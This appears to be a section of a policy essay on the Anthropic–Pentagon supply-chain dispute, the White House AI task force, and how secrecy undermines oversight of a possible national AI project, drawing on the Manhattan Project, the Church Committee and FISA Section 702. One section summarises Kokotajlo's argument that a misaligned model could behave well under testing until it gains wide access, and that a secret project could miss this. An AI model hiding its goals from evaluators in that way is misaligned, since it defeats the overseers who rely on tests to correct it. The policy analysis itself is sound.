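| Who can pose the risk, under the law in question | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What prompted the designation | Anthropic's criticism of the government | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| The Pentagon's failure to follow required procedures | Unlawful and harmful | Harmless |
| Result | The court threw out the designation and permanently barred the government from enforcing it | The designation stands |

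The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might tamper with Claude through a "backdoor", but dropped this claim during the California case. Judge Rita Lin found that the government's only remaining complaint specific to Anthropic was about "trust". Officials said they couldn't trust a company that had criticised them in the press.

The D.C. Circuit majority accepted a different worry, that Claude might refuse to work in the middle of an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Lin had found similar evidence weak. The researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic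 had fixed the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he didn't object to the operation.

Neomi Rao, one of the two judges who later ruled for the Pentagon, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description fits Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons, which was the model's unpredictability.

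On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but the California injunction still blocks the broader measures.

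### Who should set the limits

The case for the Pentagon rests on democratic authority, since Americans elect the president and Congress but not Amodei. If every supplier wrote its own rules, commanders would have to check the terms of service before an operation, and the limits on the army would change whenever it changed suppliers. Speaking for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) says Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Amodei accepted part of the argument when he wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

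This is a good argument for finding another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may buy AI from anyone it likes, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. But the argument gives little support to Hegseth's original order, which would have forbidden a company that makes aircraft parts to use Claude in its accounts department.

Anthropic's supporters can answer that a promise to act lawfully protects people only as well as the law does. Since 2018 American police have generally needed a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company, but federal agencies have bought similar records from commercial data brokers without one. Turning such records into a detailed picture of one person's life used to take a team of analysts. AI could do it for millions of people, and buying the data would be as lawful as before.

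There is even less law on autonomous weapons. Beyond the general laws of war, the main American rule is a Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. The Pentagon therefore gives up very little by promising to follow the law on these weapons, since it writes much of that law itself.

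The Pentagon may have refused the limits on principle, as armies often do when outsiders try to restrict them, and none of this proves that it planned to spy on Americans or let Claude choose targets. Still, its leaders treated a warning about unreliable technology as a challenge to their authority. Other parts of the government kept seeking Anthropic's help. By April, the National Security Agency was deploying the company's Mythos model, according to news reports that Lin cites.

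The D.C. Circuit's ruling may also discourage other companies from setting limits. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that officials could now use a law meant for hostile or compromised suppliers against any American company whose restrictions interfere with military plans.

However, people from the security world were divided. Retired senior officers and former heads of the army, navy and air force departments backed Anthropic in court, and in October the former CIA director Leon Panetta joined those asking for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The Pentagon's hostility may therefore reflect its leaders in 2026 more than military institutions in general. This is only modestly reassuring, since a national project would have to operate under whichever leaders were in office.

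### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration has so far left most decisions about AI safety to the companies. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to internal controls and audits, and to regular discussions of safety standards. The accord is voluntary, so the government can't punish a company for ignoring it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended this approach a few days later, telling Axios that "the people at the labs" have to accept responsibility.

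Security officials nevertheless lead the government's own work. On 4 October, Trump put Clayton, who had held his intelligence post only since August, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. Its three vice chairs are Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, among the members. The venture capitalist David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice also take part as outsiders.

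Under its charter, the force is to review the risks of AI and how companies and agencies now report hacks and other incidents, then recommend how the government could respond better using its existing powers. Mint adds that Clayton must develop plans for "SI-enabled threats", or threats that involve AI. But officials told the Wall Street Journal that the force would leave the industry to manage most of the risks.

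Clayton has said the president asked that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and that the interests of the American people come first. These aims conflict whenever a safety measure would reduce the country's lead. The charter's focus on incidents suggests that the force will take seriously the harms others might do with AI. It is less clear that the force would challenge a dangerous Pentagon project, since Hegseth is a member and Michael is a vice chair.

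Any such challenge would also have to come from inside the administration. The force reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, among others, in January 2025. The intelligence agencies have also sought a bigger part in evaluating advanced models, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*.

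By early December the force had produced little that outsiders could judge beyond the dates companies had given it for their audits and internal controls. According to Bracewell, the Justice Department's own task force is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. If the force's 120-day deadline runs from Trump's announcement, its report is due around 1 February 2027. The White House could then extend the force's work or transfer it to a permanent agency.

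## What secrecy takes away from oversight

The public learned about the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic because Anthropic, as a private company, could talk to reporters and go to court. The government would probably classify most of a national AI project. Classification legally restricts government information to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. It protects real secrets, but it also shuts out most of the people who would normally notice that an agency had gone wrong.

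### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists follow *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) in distinguishing two ways for a legislature to watch an agency. On a "police patrol", legislators examine a sample of the agency's work without waiting for a complaint, by holding hearings, reading files and ordering audits. With "fire alarms", they give citizens, companies and pressure groups the right to see what an agency decides and to object, then look into the complaints that seem serious. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had good reasons to prefer alarms, which take less of legislators' time and often reveal things an inspector would miss. They were answering scholars who had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it patrolled so little. Later Congresses seem to have patrolled more, at least in domestic policy, according to data from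 the political scientist Joel Aberbach cited in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, a paper on intelligence oversight.

Suppose a regulator approves a dangerous pesticide. A farm worker falls ill, her doctor notices similar cases, a university chemist repeats the manufacturer's tests, a competitor complains and a newspaper prints the story. Any of them could raise the alarm. If the pesticide were a classified weapon, the farm worker might never find out what had made her ill, the chemist couldn't get a sample, the competitor would have no results to dispute and the newspaper wouldn't know about it.

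Even people who suspect that a secret program has harmed them may be unable to challenge it in court. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled on a challenge to a surveillance law by lawyers, journalists and campaigners. It dismissed the case because they couldn't prove that the government was likely to intercept their messages, and any proof of that was secret.

Secrecy does the most damage to the alarms that prompt overseers to act, and intelligence oversight depends heavily on them. An E-International Relations discussion of Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance describes intelligence oversight as "overwhelmingly reactive". The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* recounts that Congress set up its first big investigations of the intelligence agencies in 1975, after press reports about the CIA.

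### The inspectors who remain

Legislators with access to secrets can still check on agencies themselves, but they don't do it much. For *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011), Amy Zegart interviewed more than 80 intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff, and nearly all of them thought oversight was bad and getting worse. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, including secret ones, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Between 1985 and 2005 the Senate Intelligence Committee considered an average of six bills a year, compared with 241 for the Commerce Committee.

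These counts are a crude measure of oversight, partly because the Commerce Committee deals with everything from shipping to broadcasting and so sees more bills. Zegart also points out that fear of a future hearing can stop officials from trying something, and that the statistics don't capture this kind of oversight.

Her explanation is mostly that members lack expertise and gain few votes from overseeing intelligence. Only two of the 535 members of Congress had ever worked in an intelligence agency. A former chairman of the Senate committee said that learning the basics usually took half of a member's eight-year term on the committee. Members can't tell voters much about the work, and it brings nothing to their districts, so the ambitious ones tend to avoid it. They also have to read classified papers in a secure room, and one staff member estimated that fewer than half of them did. Few of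 their personal staff had clearances. Auditors at the Government Accountability Office couldn't fill the gap, because only 73 of the office's employees held the clearance needed for the most sensitive intelligence.

Secrecy also weakens Congress's control over intelligence spending. One set of committees approves intelligence programmes and another funds them. If the first rejects a programme, agencies can quietly ask the second to fund it anyway. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted twice to cancel a spy satellite programme whose cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, but the appropriators kept paying for it. Outsiders learned of the dispute in 2004 only because Senator John D. Rockefeller IV complained about it on the Senate floor. If the dispute had been about an ordinary weapon, such as a fighter plane, rival manufacturers and the press would have known about it and joined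 in.

The executive can also stop briefing the legislature. Good Authority reported that in August 2020, about two months before a presidential election, the director of national intelligence announced he would cut back briefings to Congress on election security.

Zegart argues that even if agencies told Congress everything at once, oversight would probably improve little, because members wouldn't know what to ask. An AI project could therefore brief a committee fully and still escape serious scrutiny. Her figures are at least 15 years old, though, and part of her explanation may not apply to AI. Voters ignored spy satellites, but they have strong views about AI, so members might want a seat on a committee that oversaw it.

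### What an insider can do

When secrecy keeps outsiders from raising the alarm, a warning is most likely to come from someone who works on the project. An engineer at an intelligence agency, for example, might believe that the safety tests of a new model are misleading. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, she can take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who investigates the agency from inside and reports to both its head and Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the engineer can approach the committees herself, but she must first tell the agency and follow its instructions for contacting them securely.

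The Act's definition of an urgent concern covers serious abuses, lawbreaking and false statements to Congress, and excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". The engineer would have a strong case if someone had falsified the tests, but if she only thought her superiors were accepting too much risk, they could call it a difference of opinion. Many of the most important disputes about AI safety are likely to be about how much risk to accept.

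Senior officials can also block the channel. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's call with the president of Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. Congress learned that the complaint existed because the inspector general told the committees. Federal rules forbid agencies to punish people who use the channel, but intelligence employees mostly have to seek protection within the executive branch rather than sue.

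An engineer who went to a newspaper would face the Espionage Act of 1917, which punishes disclosing national defence information with up to ten years in prison for each offence. American courts haven't accepted the public's need to know as a defence. Employees who worry about both routes may say nothing. A Senate committee looked for analysts who had felt political pressure over Iraq's weapons and found none. Richard Kerr, a former intelligence official, told the committee, "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you."

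### Thompson's dilemma and Sagar's doubts

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999) that some policies work only if they are secret, which prevents citizens from holding anyone to account for them. Chinen (2009), in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, quotes his observation that "the act of evaluating defeats the policy". For example, a public debate about which houses the police should search tomorrow would give the occupants time to remove any evidence.

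Thompson answers that the decision to keep a secret must be public. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), he and Amy Gutmann allowed officials to hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that they were hiding something. Citizens could then decide in advance whether they approved, and examine the details afterwards. Unmarked police cars pass this test because people know that the police use them and could vote to forbid them, even without knowing which cars they are.

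A national AI project could pass too, if the government announced the project's existence and purpose, what kinds of information it would withhold, and who would see that information. The early-access scheme of 2026 only partly passes, because the public knows it exists but hasn't seen its terms.

The political theorist Rahul Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), doubts that Thompson's rule can restrain an unwilling government. Some secrets become useless once officials admit to having them, and the executive, which the rule was supposed to restrain, judges which secrets those are. Sagar compares this to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence". For decades the US government said it couldn't safely reveal even its total intelligence budget. It now publishes the total every year with no obvious harm, so the old claim looks exaggerated.

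Sagar then considers who else might regulate secrets:

- *Courts* have had the power since 1974 to decide for themselves whether the government is right to withhold a classified document. They have used it timidly. Judges say that intelligence chiefs see "the whole picture" and they don't, and in hundreds of cases they have almost always let the government keep the document secret.
- *Congress* depends on the executive for information. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned about the warrantless wiretapping programme from the news. "What do I know?" Senator Ron Wyden said. "I'm only on the Intelligence Committee." Even a fully informed committee would meet in secret, so voters couldn't tell whether its majority was protecting a president of the same party or using secrets to hurt a president of the other.
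- *Later inquiries* can work in public once the danger has passed, but they need the government of the day to release the records, and someone may already have destroyed them.
- *Leakers* do better at exposing abuses, because they don't need official permission. But leaking is illegal, readers can't check an anonymous source, and nobody elected the leaker or the reporter. Sagar leaves open whether the cure is worse than the disease. His best hope is that competing news organisations will expose one another's mistakes.

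Sagar looks for a regulator that citizens have good reason to trust without seeing its work, and unsurprisingly finds none. Several imperfect checks together could still catch more than any one of them alone. But his criticism of later inquiries applies especially strongly to AI, because an inquiry can correct a surveillance programme after ten years but can do little about an AI system that has already escaped human control.

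### Kokotajlo's case against building AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, made a similar argument about AGI in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He began by predicting that whoever builds AGI will hide it for some months. He guessed that companies already had new capabilities three to nine months before announcing them. He expected the gap to grow because the leaders of an AGI project would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down. As AI took over more of the research, fewer employees would need to know.

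A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI was safe. A similarly small group of company leaders and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. They might have to choose, for example, whether to redesign a system so that people could monitor its reasoning, which would take time and money and make the system less capable.

Kokotajlo expects the White House to be among the insiders, even if the project's leaders are selfish. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew about it and had agreed that it must be kept from China would see the whistleblower as a traitor. He would also lack the technical knowledge to judge the safety argument, and any expert he consulted might leak the secret.

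Such a small group could easily miss a mistake, and Kokotajlo worries most about mistakes that an AI system tries to conceal. Developers can try to fix a problem that shows up in a test, but a model with unintended goals might behave well until it has wide access to the company's computers. He thinks the most likely result is superhuman AI that is misaligned, meaning that its goals aren't what they should be, while the people in charge believe it is aligned. In a footnote he seems to give full alignment about a 35% chance, but his figures are only a rough guess, since they add up to 95% and include a category he never defines. Even if the AI were aligned, the few people who controlled it would have unprecedented power.

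Finally, he argues that this secrecy wouldn't keep information from the rivals it was aimed at, as with the Manhattan Project, which hid its work less successfully from Stalin than from Congress.

Kokotajlo's first prediction hasn't held up very well for companies. Outsiders had the British test results for Mythos Preview within about a week of its announcement. But a national project, unlike a company, might have no customers to impress. In the United States, the government has been more secretive than the companies, since it won't let its own testing institute publish assessments. Kokotajlo's claim about the president is less certain, because a president could just as well suspect the project's leaders of manipulating him and want a second opinion.

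### Why he changed his mind about openness

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make AGI more dangerous, because rivals would hurry and the winner would be whoever cut the most corners. He now thinks rivals will hurry as much as they can anyway, and that China will learn of the important developments even if Americans don't. He had also hoped that well-intentioned people would build AGI first. He now thinks even they would be tempted to abuse so much power, for instance to avoid standing trial for reckless decisions made along the way.

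He doesn't want developers to publish their models' weights, which terrorists could use. He proposes a middle course that would let the public know what the latest systems can do and watch how the people in charge decide. Once a model reached a certain score, the company would have to publish the best results of its internal systems. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in use inside the company. The company would publish its safety case and invite comments, and employees could criticise it publicly without asking permission. Stix and colleagues propose a more cautious approach, in which safety information goes to cleared staff and selected government agencies.

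A reader's comment under *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objects that openness wouldn't spread power, because whoever chooses a superintelligence's goals would hold it, and that publicity might only prompt the government to seize the project. Kokotajlo concedes that the same small, biased group would still make the decisions. He claims only that more people could influence those decisions, and that a group planning to take over would find it harder to surprise everyone else. He is "not confident" in the argument, and is less confident in his particular proposals.

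### How much more would extra reviewers find?

Kokotajlo expects openness to bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to bear on the safety case. A simple calculation shows why that might matter. Suppose a safety case contains a fatal flaw, and each reviewer has a 1% chance of finding it, whatever the others do. The chance that all *n* reviewers miss it is 0.99^*n*, so:

chance that someone finds it = 1 − 0.99^*n*

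Thirty reviewers would find the flaw 26% of the time and 300 would find it 95% of the time.

Real reviewers aren't fully independent of one another. Colleagues have often studied under the same people, and they use the same tests and read one another's reports. If they ask the same AI model for help, they may also repeat its mistakes. Security clearances narrow the group further, because the United States normally grants them only to its own citizens, and many of the world's best AI researchers aren't US citizens.

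To see what this does to the figures, suppose there is a 50% chance that the flaw lies in an assumption all the reviewers share, in which case none of them will find it. Otherwise, each has a 2% chance. A single reviewer still finds the flaw 1% of the time on average, but extra reviewers help much less:

| Reviewers | Fully independent | With a shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 26% | 23% |
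| 300 | 95% | 50% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, similar reviewers can't find the flaw more than 50% of the time, however many there are. Two groups of 150, each with its own unrelated blind spot, would find it about 73% of the time. A project that wanted to catch its own errors would therefore gain more from adding people who think differently than from adding more people like its existing staff.

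The project's defenders could reply that insiders are better reviewers because they can see the training data and question the engineers, while an outsider might have only a monitored connection to the model. If each insider had a 10% chance of finding the flaw, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of 30 insiders working independently would find it. Outsiders would also raise many false alarms, which the project's busiest people would have to read. But the insiders' advantage disappears if the flaw lies in something they all take for granted. Anyone who did find it would still have to persuade the people in charge, and that may be easier when the finding is public.

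### What needs to stay secret

Some reasons for secrecy are good. A thief who copied a model's weights could remove its safeguards. If testers find that a model can break into a common operating system, publishing the method before engineers fix the weakness would help criminals. A report on how a model could help make a biological weapon might serve as partial instructions. Making intelligence about foreign AI projects public can also stop governments from collecting more. Chinen gives the example of the Americans who broke Japan's diplomatic codes before Pearl Harbor and couldn't reveal what they knew without losing the source.

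Officials also need some privacy to think. The philosopher Sissela Bok, whom Chinen cites, noted that people may stop considering unpopular options if they must do so in public. An adviser who wants to tell the president that a favourite project is unsafe might speak more freely in private. But as Blog of the APA (2026) argues, the public can't hold officials to account unless it knows what they are doing and why. Advice can stay private while the government publishes its decision and the reasons for it.

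These arguments justify hiding particular facts, but not a whole project. For each kind of information, the table compares what an enemy could do with it and why outsiders need it.

| Information | Use to a rival or criminal | Use to outside overseers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | The finished product | Little, if they can test the model without copying it |
| Training methods | Could save months of research | Helps to explain the model's behaviour |
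| Weapon instructions and unrepaired software flaws | A means of attack | Little beyond knowing that they exist |
| Capabilities and test scores | Reveals how far the project has got | Shows how urgent the dangers are |
| The safety case | Might reveal how to evade safeguards | Lets them find its mistakes |
| Who decides, and by what rules | Very little | Tells them whom to hold responsible |

Capabilities are the hardest case for disclosure. A rival that learns something is possible may put more money into achieving it, and a government that fears falling behind might attack the leader. But secrecy can alarm a rival too, as it did when the Soviet Union hid how few long-range missiles it had. Kokotajlo thinks project leaders will exaggerate the harm from disclosure, since China probably knows most of what they would reveal. His argument seems more plausible for test scores than for the methods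 behind them.

A safety case can usually be split into public and secret parts. The public could read why the developers think their monitoring would catch a dangerous model, while exactly what triggers an alarm stayed secret. Someone with a security clearance would still need to check that the secret part supported the published conclusion. The names and powers of the people who can order or stop a model's deployment don't need to be secret. A spy could do little with that information, and Congress wouldn't know whom to question without it.

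## What past secret programmes show

Governments have run dangerous programmes in secret before, and historians can now read many of the files. They show from whom officials withheld information, which checks were supposed to catch mistakes, and how long it took anyone to find them. Some abuses stayed hidden for decades, but secret organisations also did some difficult things well.

### The Manhattan Project

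The project that built the atomic bomb employed about 130,000 people at its peak, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Most Americans first heard of it on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima. Most members of Congress had funded the bomb without knowing it. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* explains that an innocuous clause authorised $800 million in 1944 and only eight legislators knew its purpose. The leaders who knew told other members that the money was for the war effort and should not be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

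The Manhattan Project was never completely secret. Patterson (1945), the under-secretary of war, noted that officials had mentioned it "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in closed sessions, and that members had heard a good deal about it from their constituents. Senator Harry Truman asked about the unexplained spending until Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, persuaded him to drop his investigation. Truman later spent almost three months as vice president without learning what the money was for. Stimson and General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, briefed him fully on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president, according to a history from OSTI, an office of the Department of Energy. The United States dropped the first atomic bomb on Japan less than 15 weeks after that briefing.

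A few physicists handled the most alarming question among themselves. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might make the nitrogen in the air fuse, releasing heat that would make more nitrogen fuse until the whole atmosphere burned. The answer depended on a ratio:

safety factor = energy lost as radiation ÷ energy gained from fusion

As long as this ratio stays above 1, hot air cools faster than fusion can heat it and the reaction dies out. Hans Bethe soon concluded that the ratio would stay above 1. A year after the first test, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). They deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts, but the lowest ratio they found was about 1.6, at temperatures that no bomb then planned could reach. They still thought further work was "highly desirable".

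They were right about the atmosphere. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord compares their calculation with one that went wrong. In March 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo, which they expected to release about as much energy as 6 million tons of TNT. It released the equivalent of 15 million tons. The physicists had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react, but it reacted strongly. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. In both cases, small groups of excellent physicists worked in secret on an unprecedented question, and an error in the first case would have killed everyone.

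Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects equally serious arguments inside an AGI project, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation". The physicists could compare two quantities they roughly understood, but AI researchers have no similar laws for predicting what goals a model will acquire in training.

Some of the project's scientists also objected to how the government planned to use the bomb. The Department of Energy (2010) recounts that an Allied mission had dispelled the fear of a German bomb in 1944. In June 1945 seven scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. Four senior physicists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Leo Szilárd collected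 70 signatures on a petition asking the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen the surrender terms and refused them. He sent it through official channels, but Groves held it up, and it reached Stimson's office while Truman was abroad. The army classified the petition.

According to WGBH, the scientists who favoured a demonstration of the atomic bomb couldn't get an audience with Truman, and he never knew of their reservations. He might well have decided to use the bomb even if he had known, since his military advisers thought it would save American lives. But the secrecy let the officials who favoured using the bomb decide which objections he heard.

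Army security officers did worse against Soviet spies than against American scientists. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist they accepted largely on Britain's word, described the plutonium bomb to a Soviet courier in June 1945. When Truman hinted at a powerful new weapon that July, Stalin barely reacted. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers had read wartime Soviet telegrams. The public didn't learn about another spy at the main laboratory, the young American physicist Theodore Hall, until the mid-1990s.

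### The Atomic Energy Commission

Within a year of the bomb becoming public, Congress changed who controlled it. Many scientists opposed a bill that would have left the army with a large role, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead gave the work to five civilian commissioners. The president nominated them, the Senate confirmed them, and a joint committee of both chambers oversaw them. This was a substantial reform, similar to what some people now propose for AI.

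The civilians inherited the army's secrets, though, and some of its reasons for keeping them. Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working first for the Manhattan Project and then for the commission injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it, so that they could set safety limits for workers. In April 1947 a commission official told staff not to release documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", concerns that had little to do with keeping secrets from the Soviet Union.

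A US House subcommittee described 31 radiation experiments on people in 1986, but few people paid attention. In November 1993, Eileen Welsome of the *Albuquerque Tribune* published the names of several people whom doctors had injected with plutonium, 48 years after the first injection. President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which reported in October 1995 that the government had sponsored about 4,000 human radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974. The committee thought most of them had probably harmed nobody, because they used only traces of radioactive material. But it also found that officials had hidden some of the work to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. Clinton apologised, the government paid some of the families, and in 1997 he ordered stricter protection for people taking part in secret research.

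From 1954 the commission also had the conflicting jobs of promoting the nuclear power industry and regulating its safety. Critics said that promotion usually came first. The conflict of interest was no secret, and a committee of Congress was watching the commission, but the arrangement lasted 20 years. In 1974 Congress gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved research and weapons to another agency.

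### What the Church Committee found

In 1975 the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate the American intelligence agencies. Its staff could demand files and question officials under oath, and they found abuses going back three decades. Since 1945 the NSA and its army predecessor had obtained, without a warrant, copies of millions of international telegrams from the telegraph companies. The CIA had opened letters from 1953 to 1973. The FBI had run a programme of dirty tricks against political groups from 1956, and in 1964 it sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself.

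The FBI programme came to light after burglars broke into a small FBI office in Pennsylvania in March 1971, stole its files and posted copies to newspapers. The bureau ended the programme within weeks. None of its official overseers had stopped it in the previous 15 years, although some of them knew about parts of it.

Substantial reforms followed. Both chambers of Congress created permanent intelligence committees, President Ford banned political assassination, and the attorney general wrote rules for FBI investigations. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), under which the government asks a secret court for permission before spying on people inside the United States.

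### Phone records and secret prisons

The new court didn't prevent the next large programme. In October 2001 the NSA began collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, showing who called whom, when, and for how long. From 2006 the surveillance court approved this, after hearing only from the government. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper said. Wyden knew this was wrong, but the correct answer was classified.

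Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave the documents to journalists three months later. In 2015 a federal appeals court heard from both sides and ruled publicly that the law had never authorised the collection, which the secret court had repeatedly allowed. Congress ended the collection through the USA FREEDOM Act, which OpenODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Reports 2013–2024* lists as a milestone in surveillance law. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) suggests that the agencies' surveillance powers probably last became a mainstream national topic with the Snowden disclosures.

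Congress took years to investigate the CIA's secret prisons. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the agency held at least 119 people and tortured some of them, including by waterboarding. At first it told only the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees about the programme. *The Washington Post* reported on the prisons in November 2005, but the CIA did not brief most committee members until September 2006, on the day President Bush announced the programme. The Senate committee began its main study in 2009, after learning that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations, and its staff reviewed more than six million pages of records.

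The published summary came out in December 2014. It found that at least 26 of the 119 detainees should never have been held under the CIA's own standard, and that the agency had given the White House, the Justice Department and Congress false information about how well the interrogations worked. The CIA admitted errors but denied a deliberate campaign to mislead, and most of the committee's Republicans rejected the main conclusions. During the dispute, CIA employees searched computers that the Senate staff were using, and the agency's director apologised for the search. In 2015 Congress restricted interrogators to the methods in an army manual. A Justice Department investigation into two detainees' deaths had ended without charges in 2012.

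### The FBI's searches for Americans

The most recent case, Section 702 of FISA, also has the best official numbers. Congress added the section in 2008, and it let the agencies collect the calls and messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target wrote to an American, the agencies collected that message too, and the FBI could search for it without a warrant if the search was reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

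In April 2022 the surveillance court described more than 278,000 FBI searches that broke the rules. Agents had looked up people connected with the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd, people with suspected links to the 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* reports that the court had found frequent violations since 2018. The court warned that it might cut the number of FBI staff with access to the data, but approved the programme again after the FBI agreed to new safeguards. For example, staff now had to choose deliberately to search the Section 702 data and give specific reasons for looking up an American. ODNI published the ruling 13 months later, in *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* (2023).

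The safeguards seem to have worked, at least at first sight. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official summary, gives these counts of FBI searches for Americans:

| Year | Searches |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Officials called the last change a slight increase, although it was 34%. A larger problem is that the FBI didn't count every search. Around August 2024, Justice Department lawyers noticed a filter that let staff choose a person from a list of those in contact with a target and read their messages without leaving a record of a search. Glenn Gerstell, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, calls the overall drop dramatic in CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026). He thinks most of the filtered searches would have complied with the rules anyway, but adds that "we don't have the data".

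Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* disputes FBI director Kash Patel's claim to Congress that more than 99% of the bureau's searches are compliant. A rate like that covers only recorded searches. If 99% of the 7,413 searches in 2025 followed the rules, but staff had made another 1,000 improper searches without logging them, the true rate would be about 87%. The 1,000 is hypothetical, and nobody outside the agencies can say whether it is too high or too low.

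In March 2026 the court objected to such filters but still approved another year of surveillance. Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* reports that the government still hadn't published this ruling in October, though its own 180-day deadline had passed on 13 September. So Congress was debating whether to renew the law while the public couldn't read the latest finding on how the agencies had used it.

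Congress has at least debated Section 702, which it has always given an expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* notes that most changes to the law have come when it was due for renewal. In the 2024 renewal, Congress wrote many of the FBI's new safeguards into law. The next renewal failed. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports that privacy-minded members of both parties wanted a warrant requirement, which intelligence officials opposed, and that Congress could agree only on short extensions.

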